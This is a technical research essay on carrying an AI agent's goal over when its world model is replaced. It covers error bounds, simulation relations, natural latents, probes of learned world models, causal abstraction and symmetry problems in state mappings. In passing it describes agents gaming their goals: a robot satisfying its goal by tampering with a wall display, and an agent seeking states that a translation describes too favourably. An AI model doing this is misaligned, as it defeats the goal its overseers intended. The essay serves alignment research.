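With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. If ε is 0.001, the bound on the loss is 0.99 × 0.001 × 100/0.01 = 9.9 out of 100. The sloping floor has the same ε and a loss of 9, so the bound is not especially pessimistic. The loss is this large because roughly the next 100 steps matter at this discount factor, and a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step adds up to about 1 in 10.

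This answers a question left over from probabilistic refinement, which fails when the old model gives a probability of 0.8 and the new one gives 0.79. If an error of that size can occur at every step, the bound on the loss is 99 out of 100, and a box that rolls away with a probability of 0.01 per step actually loses about half its value. Keeping the loss below 1% of the range requires an ε of about 0.0001 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.00001 when γ is 0.999, so a more patient agent needs greater accuracy.

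The bound also assumes a fixed policy. An agent that picks the best policy according to the wrong model can lose twice as much, because it may underestimate the value of the truly optimal policy by Δ and overestimate the value of the one it picks by Δ.

A small ε does not show that the goal is right. The pulled-back goal gives each new state the reward of its old counterpart, so the rewards match by definition for any φ. If the two rooms behave alike, a map that swaps them has an ε of zero. For a given φ, the bound limits how much a plan's value can differ between the old model and the new one. An auditor who calculated that a plan was worth 80 in the old model can conclude that it is worth at least 70.1 in the new one. If φ sends some states to the wrong old state, the goal itself changes, and the auditor needs a separate estimate of how often that happens.

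### Fifty updates in a row

An agent that keeps learning will replace its model many times. Exact maps compose, as refinement mappings do, so the translated goal is as good after 50 exact updates as it was after the first. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) proves that composition also holds for simulation relations between control systems whose signals are of different kinds.

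Errors in approximate maps can add up. If each of the 50 maps sends 0.5% of cases to the wrong place, together they misplace 25% of cases in the worst case, where the errors never overlap. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, the figure is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. A developer who updates a model every week would reach that error rate within a year, though each update would have looked 99.5% accurate. The 25% limit holds only if each map's error rate is measured on the cases that the final agent meets, as they reach that map through the chain.

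Errors in the predictions also add up. Bisimulation metrics obey the triangle inequality, so the distance across several updates is at most the sum of the distances for each update. If each update can lower the value by up to 9.9 out of 100, then after 11 updates the combined bound exceeds 100 and guarantees nothing. The true worst case is a little better. If each of 50 updates reveals another 0.001 chance per step that the box rolls away, the chance reaches 0.05 per step and the value falls from 100 to about 17.

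The developer can instead map each new model directly to the original one, so that only one map contributes errors. This requires keeping the original model and finding a map between models that differ much more. The chain of small maps may still help as a first guess at the direct map.

### Learned maps that come with guarantees

Partition refinement needs a list of states, which a robot with cameras and continuous coordinates doesn't have. Delgrange and colleagues learn the map instead. They run a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and record what happens. They then train a variational autoencoder on these records. This is a neural network that compresses data into a short code from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. Training produces a finite decision process, a map φ from real states to its states, and a second map from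 its actions to real ones. Standard verification programs can then check the finite process.

The quality of the approximation depends on two averages. The first is the difference in rewards between the real process and the finite one. The second is the difference between the result of taking a real step and then applying φ, and the result of applying φ first and then taking a step in the finite process. This is the comparison suggested earlier as a repair for de Blanc's divergence criterion. Previous bounds on the bisimulation distance used the worst case over all states, which is often infeasible to measure. The averages cover only the states that the policy visits, so one can estimate them from samples with a known level of confidence. The method assumes that the policy keeps returning to the same states, that rewards are bounded and that φ preserves the labels.

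A model's average error over visited states can be small even when its error in a rare state is large. The average can also become outdated when the agent changes its policy and starts to visit other states. *Deep SPI* (2025) addresses the second problem by limiting how far each update may move the policy. The paper proves that, within that limit, the policy improves steadily as long as the learned model predicts rewards and transitions well. On a standard set of Atari games, the method matched and often beat PPO, a widely used algorithm without this guarantee.

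Both methods build the simpler model to fit the detailed one. When we transfer a goal, the simpler model already exists, because somebody stated the goal in it. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) starts with two given systems and trains one network to recognise which pairs of states correspond and another, the interface, to translate commands. For each command to the simple system, the interface must give the detailed system a command that keeps the two in corresponding states. If it always succeeds, the systems' outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other forever.

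The training checks these conditions only at the points of a grid. The method covers the points in between by using a limit on how fast each system and each network can change (its Lipschitz constant). If a condition holds at a grid point by a large enough margin, it holds throughout the surrounding cell. In one experiment, *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* connects a model of a car with three state variables to one with five. The target was to keep the cars' positions within 0.02 of each other, and training took 20 minutes on a single graphics card. The other experiment, from a single to a double pendulum, took 12 hours.

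This carries over goals that nobody has written down. If the controller of the simple car always stays more than 0.02 away from obstacles, the detailed car will avoid them too. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) uses a similar relation to transfer a kind of safety proof called a barrier function. The function is non-negative in safe states, and the controller must keep it from falling below zero. However, both systems in such a pair must already report the same outputs. Nadali and colleagues assume someone has supplied a "semantic anchor" that connects, for instance, the position in one model with the position in the other. A goal about positions then needs no further translation, but the anchor doesn't help translate goals about anything else.

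Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani (2025), in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, extend the method to systems with random disturbances. The guarantee becomes a minimum probability that the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, with 99% confidence:

| Systems (number of state variables) | Training time | Tolerance | Guaranteed probability | Test runs that exceeded the tolerance |
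|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 1 to 2 | 4 minutes | 0.1 | 94.7% | 3 of 10,000 |
| Vehicle, 3 to 5 | 2 hours | 1 | 92.9% | 52 of 10,000 |
| Pendulum, 2 to 4 | 2.5 hours | 0.1 | 85.7% | 867 of 10,000 |
| Ship, 3 to 6 | not reported | none | none | not reported |

The test runs are better evidence than the guarantees, because the reported settings don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires checking every point of a grid over all pairs of states. For the pendulums, the reported grid spacing is 0.001 and each of the six variables spans a range of 1, so the grid has 10¹⁸ points, which is more than any graphics card can check in 2.5 hours. The grid for the smallest vehicle is manageable, at about 10 million points, but the reported safety margin is 0.001 and the theorem requires about 0.012 at that spacing. The 2024 paper's spacing similarly implies at least 10 billion grid cells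 for the cars, but its data set has 50 million points.

Nadali and colleagues say that a guarantee is infeasible for the ship because it would take too many samples. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the internal state of a learned world model often consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because a suitable relation may exist even if training doesn't converge.

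In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to bound the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. This requires less than finding a relation that keeps the two systems together. An engineer can then design a controller for the simple model that tolerates a gap of that size. They prove that the bound holds over the whole state space, including states outside the training data, and demonstrate it on a wheeled robot and a pendulum. The proof covers only the gap to the simulator, so its value for the real system depends on how accurate the simulator is.

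*Differentiable Exact Learning* (November 2026) takes a newer approach and extracts finite-state controllers from neural ones. If the finite controller provably behaves the same as an expert, the proof also applies to the neural controller under either of two assumptions. One is that no further run of the network would change the graph of states and steps found in the sample runs. The other is for networks whose internal state always stays close to one of a fixed set of clean states. Let μ be the smallest lead in score that the right action has over its competitors when the state is clean. A deviation of at most ε from the clean state can reduce that lead by up to ε, and rounding each score by up to ρ can reduce it by up to another 2ρ. As long as ε + 2ρ is less than μ, the network always picks the right action.

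With such a margin, a small error has no effect on behaviour, whereas in the sloping floor example every small error took away some value. But the theorem assumes that the deviation stays below ε for every valid input, however long the network runs. The finite controller must also exist, which seems plausible for a network trained to follow a definite procedure, but much less so for a general world model.

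### Quantities that any adequate model must contain

All of these methods need both models to be available. But someone who states a goal today wants to know that it will translate into models nobody has built yet. Wentworth and Lorell prove when this is possible for a single latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements in two places. A latent variable is a *mediator* if the observables are independent once we know its value, so it accounts for everything they have in common. It is *redundantly encoded* if each observable alone determines it. A variable that meets both conditions is called a *natural latent*. Assume that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each model's latent variable is a mediator. Then the old model's variable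 is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's variable, whatever the new one is, exactly when the old variable is also redundantly encoded. The function maps the new variable to the old one, the same direction as φ.

The main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to work out the temperature very precisely, so temperature is redundantly encoded. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the exact motions in one portion from those in the other, so temperature is also a mediator.

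To see why the guarantee holds, suppose some value of the new variable left it open whether the gas was hot or cold. The new variable is a mediator, so the two portions would be independent given that value, and there would be some chance that the first was in a hot state and the second in a cold one. But the two portions always indicate the same temperature, so each value of the new variable must fix the temperature.

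The converse also holds. X₁ is itself a mediator, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. A new model could therefore use X₁ as its latent variable. If the old variable is a function of *every* possible new one, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which means it is redundantly encoded.

This is encouraging for de Blanc's original agent, whose goal was about temperature. Even if its new model contains no atoms as the agent knew them, the temperature can be computed from that model as long as the model explains why different parts of the region give matching readings.

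Real variables rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem comes with error bounds. If the new variable fails to be a mediator by at most a bits of information, and each observable leaves at most b bits of uncertainty about the old variable, then the new variable leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about the old one. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The old variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually has the same majority, so seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the old variable on average. The coin's bias is a perfect mediator, so it must leave at most about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair coin flip.

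Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read off either observable and the two are independent given that quantity. Stochastic natural latents, which are partly random even when both observables are known, are easier to test for in data than deterministic ones. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate deterministic one. One step was invalid, and a new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. It showed that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, and others have since reduced this bound to 96. That still allows a total error of 0.01 bits to become 0.96 bits, so the result is not yet much use in practice. The smallest possible factor is at least 1.9 and may be close to that.

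### When the new model predicts something else

The theorem assumes that both models predict the observables equally well, but people usually replace a model because its predictions were wrong. The assumption can still hold if an agent changes only how it represents things, as Arbital expects for diamonds, because such a change can leave every prediction the same. The models' predictions also need to match only for X₁ and X₂. For example, classical and quantum physics differ about single atoms but predict nearly the same readings for two thermometers in a warm room.

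The proof doesn't even require the two models to agree fully. Suppose two cameras both show which room a box is in, and the old model gives a rule for reading the room off each picture. The new model may predict different pictures, perhaps because it includes shadows, but suppose it predicts that the two rules still always give the same room. Then the argument about hot and cold works entirely within the new model, and any mediator between the pictures determines the room. If the new model predicts that the two readings differ 1% of the time, the error bound gives at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the room. The room itself doesn't have to be a mediator, and in this example it isn't, because both pictures also show where in the room the box is.

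The guarantee fails if the two readings disagree in the new model. In Newtonian physics, any good clock shows "the time". Relativity predicts that clocks in relative motion drift apart, so no single quantity can be read off all of them. Clocks on navigation satellites, for instance, gain about 38 microseconds a day relative to clocks on the ground. An agent can ignore this for most purposes, but the old variable no longer has an exact counterpart. An agent can also make the readings disagree, for example by heating only one of the two thermometers.

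A goal can also depend on something that present observations don't encode at all, such as the room where the box started, and in that case the theorem gives no guarantee. Many human goals may be more like this than like temperature. For example, whether someone gave consent can depend on a single conversation that left no trace anywhere else.

Even when the guarantee holds, it is only a guarantee that a function exists. A new model could use one camera's whole picture as its latent variable, as in the proof of the converse. The function from that variable to the room would then be a complete image recogniser, and the theorem doesn't show how to build it.

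## Can a map between learned models be found?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that a function from the new model to the old one exists, but someone still has to find it. Most methods for finding one start from systems whose states and steps are known. A trained neural network comes as a long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The list doesn't indicate which patterns of internal activity represent which states of the world, or whether any do.

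### Does a network contain a state machine?

Every sequence model contains a state machine in a trivial sense. A sequence model reads a series of symbols, called tokens, and predicts the next one, so we can treat every possible series as a state and every added token as a step. But this machine never returns to an earlier state, because the series only gets longer, so it cannot represent "the box is back in room B". A useful state machine has to treat many different histories as the same state.

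Under the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, two histories can be merged into one state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of strings of 0s and 1s, where a string is acceptable if it contains an even number of 1s. What may follow depends only on whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, so two states are enough. Whenever a finite number of states is enough, the smallest machine that accepts the same strings is unique except for the names of its states.

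Vafa, Chen and colleagues built two tests on this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network allows the continuations that distinguish them. Both tests use only the network's outputs, but the tester has to know the true state machine.

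Earlier tests checked only whether the next token was legal, and such a test can be far too easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns. Networks trained on these routes chose a legal next turn almost every time. But the one trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for compression, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. They drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they replaced one in ten of the shortest-route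 network's turns with a random legal turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network, despite earlier findings that had looked like strong evidence that the networks had no coherent model to map from. They averaged the network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each. Comparing the current activity with these patterns shows where the taxi is. For 99.6% of intersections, this method is right at least 90% of the time.

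The network also uses the patterns. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for another one. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose a move that would have been right from the other intersection, compared with 8% when they used patterns from random intersections. In a test close to the step condition, they fitted a simple linear formula to identify the next intersection from the network's activity at the current one and the next move. The formula was correct in 89% of cases, counting only intersections they had not used to fit it.

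The network's errors come mostly from losing track of the current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 patterns in a space where about 244 dimensions account for most of the variation, so the patterns overlap. On long routes far from the destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. These errors also explain the compression scores. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test and found that the network represented the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair. The 94 pairs that failed did so because the network lost track of its position later, during the continuation.

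The networks trained on shorter routes do much worse by the same internal measure:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with random traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

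A map from a network's internal activity to the states of a simpler model can exist even if the network's behaviour looks incoherent. Whether it exists depends heavily on the training data and can't be inferred from the share of the network's moves that are legal.

### When the information is there but unused

Results from chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on chess games and had each one play against an adversary that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. The networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests, but the adversary provoked illegal moves from all 24. One network trained on 16 million human games resisted better than most, yet after an opening of 60 random moves, the adversary got an illegal move out of it in 86%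 of games.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes, small classifiers that read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. For the four networks trained on the 16 million human games, between 81% and 98% of the illegal moves in one type of attack were also illegal on the board that the probe read out. The network made these moves even though the correct board could be read from its activity. A map from that activity to chess positions would therefore be accurate but would still be a poor guide to the network's moves.

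The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer before each network's output. In the Manhattan network, Beckmann and colleagues read positions best at layer 18 of 48 and edited them best at layer 11. An earlier layer of a chess network could also contain a board representation that drives the network's moves.

A network may also keep only part of the state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that predicted moves in the board game Othello and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the true ones. The allowed moves aren't enough to judge a goal such as "have more black pieces than white", because two boards can allow the same moves and have different majorities. The scoreboard that kept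 only the largest number had the same problem.

The same paper describes a network that learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then retrained it to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. They found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, while a control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law. An owner whose goal is defined in terms of force couldn't assume that an accurate predictor of orbits represents force. But this is also a behavioural test, and the Manhattan case shows that such tests can miss an existing representation.

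Training networks to predict several tokens ahead can help, because it pulls together the internal states of histories that share a future. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. But it can also strengthen links that the true model forbids, which the step condition is supposed to catch. If the data contain only the routes A → C → E and B → D → E, training two steps ahead strengthens the forbidden link from A to D, because both C and D lead to E. Zhong and colleagues reduce the problem by also training the network to predict its own later internal states.

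Large general-purpose models are a harder case, since nobody can list the true states of everything they discuss. Li and colleagues speculate that one can hope to find at most a "local world model" in such systems, which explains the network's behaviour only for some inputs. A map to an old model might then work for sentences about boxes and rooms but be meaningless for other inputs.

### From steps to interventions

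Because a network can carry information it doesn't use, a good map has to do more than give correct readings. Causal abstraction adds this requirement. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, and an intervention overrides a rule and fixes the variable's value. A simple model H is a causal abstraction of a detailed model L under a map φ if, for every input x and every intervention I that φ can translate,

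φ(L run on x with I) = H run on φ(x) with φ(I)

In other words, intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. The step condition for refinement has the same form, with "take a step" in place of "intervene".

In the box example, suppose the door is locked and the new model includes a wall display that shows which room the box is in. A map that reads the room from the display passes the refinement check, because the display is right in every reachable state. But if the display is set to B while the box is in A, the display goes back to A a moment later. The old model, with its room set to B, predicts that the box stays in B. The display map therefore fails the intervention test, while the map based on the box's position passes. A robot that pursued its goal through the display map could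 satisfy the goal by tampering with the display.

The version of causal abstraction that researchers use for neural networks covers deterministic computations that run once from input to output, so it has no counterpart to refinement's liveness condition or to steps that change nothing. It can show that a world model computes its next prediction in the right way, but it gives little information about long runs.

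### Learning the map by swapping values

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to find such maps, called distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

1. Write down a simple model of how the network might solve its task, with named intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer of the network, apply a rotation to its activity, and assign some of the rotated coordinates to each variable.
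3. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. In the base run, replace the coordinates for one variable with their values from the source run, then rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the simple model and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust the rotation, leaving both models unchanged, so that the outputs match as often as possible.

The alignment map consists of the learned rotation and the assignment of coordinates. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

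A tiny network in the paper shows why the search needs a rotation. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four cases right. Suppose we guess that h₁ plays the part of the first input. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping the first input in the simple model turns the base into (1, 1), so the output should be "true". But swapping h₁ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". The guess is wrong because h₁ and h₂ are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the coordinates are just x₁ and x₂, and every swap has the predicted effect.

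Geiger and colleagues then trained a network to compare two pairs of objects and report whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural simple model has two variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches". The search found a rotation with an accuracy of 100%, while the best assignment of whole units without a rotation reached 73%. A rival simple model, in which the network merely passes on the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, no better than chance. (These scores are for the swaps used in training, and the best of three attempts.)

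Their experiment with BERT, a language model from 2018, shows that a perfect score can mislead. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "car" in place of "taxi". The search found a variable for "the first word implies the second", again with 100% accuracy. But a further search could split that representation into two parts that stored only the two words. The network had stored the words together rather than the relation between them, and the first search could reach 100% accuracy in either case.

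A search can also succeed too easily. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on an untrained network that performed no better than chance, the search still raised the accuracy above 50% when the layer was very wide. The restriction to rotations matters because, with no limit on what the alignment map may compute, a perfect map exists under mild assumptions.

To carry over a goal, one would use the old world model as the simple model and the new network as the detailed one. One would search the network for the part that plays the role of "room", and U would score whatever that part indicates. For every swap in training, one would treat the old model's answer as correct. Some of these answers will be wrong where the old model is wrong, so one has to restrict the training to situations in which the two models should agree.

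### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If the old model is a network too, there may be no simple model to write down. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm itself. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's internal activity into another's.

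Each round of the test checks whether network 1 is closer to its own variant than to network 2, and whether network 2 is closer to its own variant than to network 1. If the networks share an algorithm, neither should be systematically closer to its own variants, so each answer is "yes" about half the time and the average is one "yes" per round. If they use different algorithms, both answers should always be "yes". The score, called congruence, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

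Sun and Toneva tested whether the score is reliable on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. For each algorithm, they built 100 networks with different sizes and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruence. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflects similarities between different sorting methods.

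The results were similar for real language models on the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had worked out by hand that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families solve this task in different ways. Average congruence was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, even though the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

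A developer could use such a test as a warning. If an updated network has low congruence with its predecessor on tasks that involve the goal, the developer shouldn't assume that the old alignment map still applies. High congruence is less informative, because the test doesn't produce a map and can't detect a swap of rooms A and B, which a linear transformation can undo. The test also requires knowing which parts of each network matter for the task. For the language models, the earlier research had identified those parts.

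### Moving a concept from one network to another

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine how far a network's representation can change without breaking a causal abstraction that already works. They assume that each concept depends on its own block of coordinates, as when three numbers together encode the room. Their theorem shows that one can transform the values within each block in any reversible way, and then rearrange the coordinates, without breaking any abstraction of this kind, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

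Their counterexample uses two bits, x₁ and x₂. In the building, let x₁ be 1 if the box is in room B, and x₂ be 1 if the owner's cat is in room B. A new network stores y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if the box and the cat are in different rooms, and y₂ = x₂. This encoding loses no information, because the box is in room B exactly when y₁ and y₂ differ.

But the box and the cat no longer have separate blocks, and no rotation puts them in separate coordinates. In the old representation, "put the box in room A" means setting x₁ to 0. In the new one, it means copying the cat's room into y₁, so the right edit depends on where the cat is. Swapping values between runs also fails. Suppose the box and the cat are both in A in the base run and both in B in the source run. Then y₁ is 0 in both runs, so swapping it does nothing, and swapping both values moves the cat as well as the box.

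This is less serious than it sounds for a pulled-back goal, because U(φ(x)) only has to *read* the box's room, and φ can do that from both bits. But φ is harder to find and test, because distributed alignment search relies on swaps and so could miss a good φ.

Zaghw and colleagues also moved a concept between networks in a small experiment. Each observation was a mixture of two parts, and each part depended on two numbers, the concept s and an irrelevant detail u. They trained eleven autoencoders to compress the observations into two blocks of two numbers and reconstruct them. One served as the reference. Of the other ten, they kept four and set aside six because those reconstructed the data poorly.

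They used labelled examples to find s in the reference network only. To connect it to each of the other four, they ran the same observations through both networks and fitted a linear map with an offset from each block of the reference network to its counterpart. Then they took an instruction such as "set the first s to this value", carried it out as an edit in the reference network, and transferred the edit through the fitted map. They compared the result with the observation that the true generating process would have produced. The normalized squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 when the same networks only reconstructed an observation.

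Many edits give the same s, since u can take any value. Zaghw and colleagues chose the edit that changed the block least. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the simple model, which doesn't mention u. An agent with a goal about s would face the same choice within each fibre.

This experiment has much of what transferring goals requires: labels for the old network, observations that both networks can process, and a fitted map between them. But all the networks learned from the same data, their design matched the process that generated it, and none of them replaced another's world model with a better one.

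### Do networks converge on the same representation?

That experiment relied heavily on paired observations. If capable networks tended to learn the same representation, maps between them would be easier to find, perhaps even without pairs. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images.

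A team at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, doubted the measurements. Team member Maria Brbic says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that they began by asking why two untrained networks should get a similarity score above zero. The team's paper, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), identifies two causes. Wider networks get higher scores by chance. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best match among them scores higher even if nothing corresponds. The team shuffled the data to estimate the scores that chance alone would produce, then corrected for them.

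After the correction, the trend towards global similarity, meaning similarity in the overall arrangement of the data, largely disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. If one network places cars near other cars and animals near other animals, so does another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this agreement covered which items are neighbours but not the distances between them.

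Whether global convergence occurs is still an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a real trend, because it adjusts the maximum over all pairs of layers. They think the evidence doesn't settle the question.

The dispute has limited bearing on whether goals can be carried over. The global measures compare distances, and stretching a representation along one axis changes the distances but leaves an exact linear map back to the original. A low score therefore doesn't show that no map exists. Agreement about neighbours is also useful in itself, because with a few labelled examples of "box in A" and "box in B", we could give each new state the label of its nearest examples. This should work well in the middle of a room but would be least reliable near the doorway, where a robot that saves effort puts the box down.

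Similarity between today's networks may also come partly from shared training data. Language models learn from much of the same text, and image models from photographs that people chose to take. Two such networks can represent cars and animals similarly, but this is no evidence of what a network would do after finding a better theory of physics.

Translation between embedding spaces is a more direct test. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues reported translating embeddings from one text model to another without any paired examples. Their method uses only the overall shape of the two collections of embeddings, which suggests that text models agree on more than which texts are close together. But shape alone can't rule out the map with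 the rooms swapped, and a few labelled pairs would help more with that than any amount of unlabelled data.

One could also translate a network's activity into ordinary language and state the goal in those terms. But an agent that optimised such a goal would seek out states that the translation describes too favourably.

### The experiment that is missing

These experiments located states inside a network, matched a network to a simple algorithm, compared two networks, or transferred an edit. None of them involved an agent that had a goal in one world model, switched to a better model, and then pursued the translated goal.

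The Manhattan networks would be a good place to try this. Beckmann and colleagues compared several networks trained on random walks, including one that also learned to predict its own next internal state, and could read nearly every intersection from each network's activity. A researcher could define a goal on the older network's patterns, such as "stay south of 59th Street", and fit a map from the newer network's activity using routes that both can process. The newer network could then train on a city with a few streets closed and others added, so that the old model is wrong in places. The true street map would show whether a taxi steered by the translated goal stays south of 59th Street, and how often the fitted map puts an intersection on the wrong side of it.

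## How could anyone check that the map found is the right one?

In the Manhattan experiment, researchers could check the result against the true street map. A developer who maps a new world model to an old one usually has no correct answer to compare with. They can check that every step in the new model maps to a step the old model allows, and that edits to the network have the effects the old model predicts. But a map can pass both tests and still reverse the goal.

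Take a world with two rooms and a single action, "switch", which always moves the box to the other room. The robot's sensors give the same reading in both rooms. The old model calls the rooms A and B, and the goal is again to have the box in B. The new model has two states, 1 and 2, with the same action and the same reading. There are two ways to match the states one to one:

| | Identity | Swap |
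|---|---|---|
| State 1 maps to | A | B |
| State 2 maps to | B | A |
| Switching from state 1 to state 2 maps to | A to B, which the old model allows | B to A, which the old model allows |
| Utility of state 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of state 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both maps are refinement mappings, and both bring de Blanc's sum of divergences to zero. But a robot using the first map will try to finish with the box in state 2, while one using the second will aim for state 1. A cautious designer might give each map a probability of ½ and average the two goals, but then both states score ½ and the robot has no reason to choose one over the other.

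Two of de Blanc's requirements conflict here. Only labels distinguish these rooms, so a φ that ignores labels must send each new state to A or B with equal probability. That φ isn't an isomorphism, even though the models are identical except for their labels.

Interventions don't help identify the right map either. If someone sets the new model to state 2, the first map translates this as "put the box in B" and the second as "put the box in A", and the old model predicts the result correctly in both cases. Zaghw and colleagues rely on the fact that combining a reversible translation with an exact abstraction gives another exact abstraction. Swapping the two rooms is a reversible translation, so a correct map followed by that swap is also an exact abstraction.

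### Symmetries of the old model

The swap is an automorphism of the old model, a relabelling of its states that leaves all its steps, starting states and observations unchanged. If φ is a refinement mapping and α is an automorphism of the old model, then α(φ(x)) is a refinement mapping too. The two maps give the same goal only if

U(α(s)) = U(s)

for every old state s that φ reaches. A designer can check this condition for the whole old model before anyone has built a new one. If some automorphism changes U, then no amount of structural matching is guaranteed to carry the goal over.

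Suppose ten identical storerooms open onto a hall. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to relabel them. All of these leave the goal "keep the box out of the hall" unchanged, but most change the goal "put the box in storeroom 7". Averaging the storeroom 7 goal over all the relabellings gives every storeroom a score of 1/10. The two sides in a board game are also often nearly interchangeable. In Othello, for example, the rules treat black and white alike except for who moves first.

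Richer models have fewer exact symmetries, because any difference between the rooms that both models record will break the symmetry. But a near-symmetry can be more dangerous than an exact one, because a method that looks for the best fit will then choose one map without any sign of trouble. Suppose the door sometimes jams, and the robot can detect when it does. In the old model, a switch succeeds 90% of the time from A and 80% from B. In the new model, which is based on more data, it succeeds 83% of the time from state 1, which is really room A, and 87% from state 2, so the swapped map fits better than the correct one.

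### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutation

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can learn from science only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied a year later that this would be almost no knowledge at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Structural Realism* explains, any collection with the right number of things has any structure you like.

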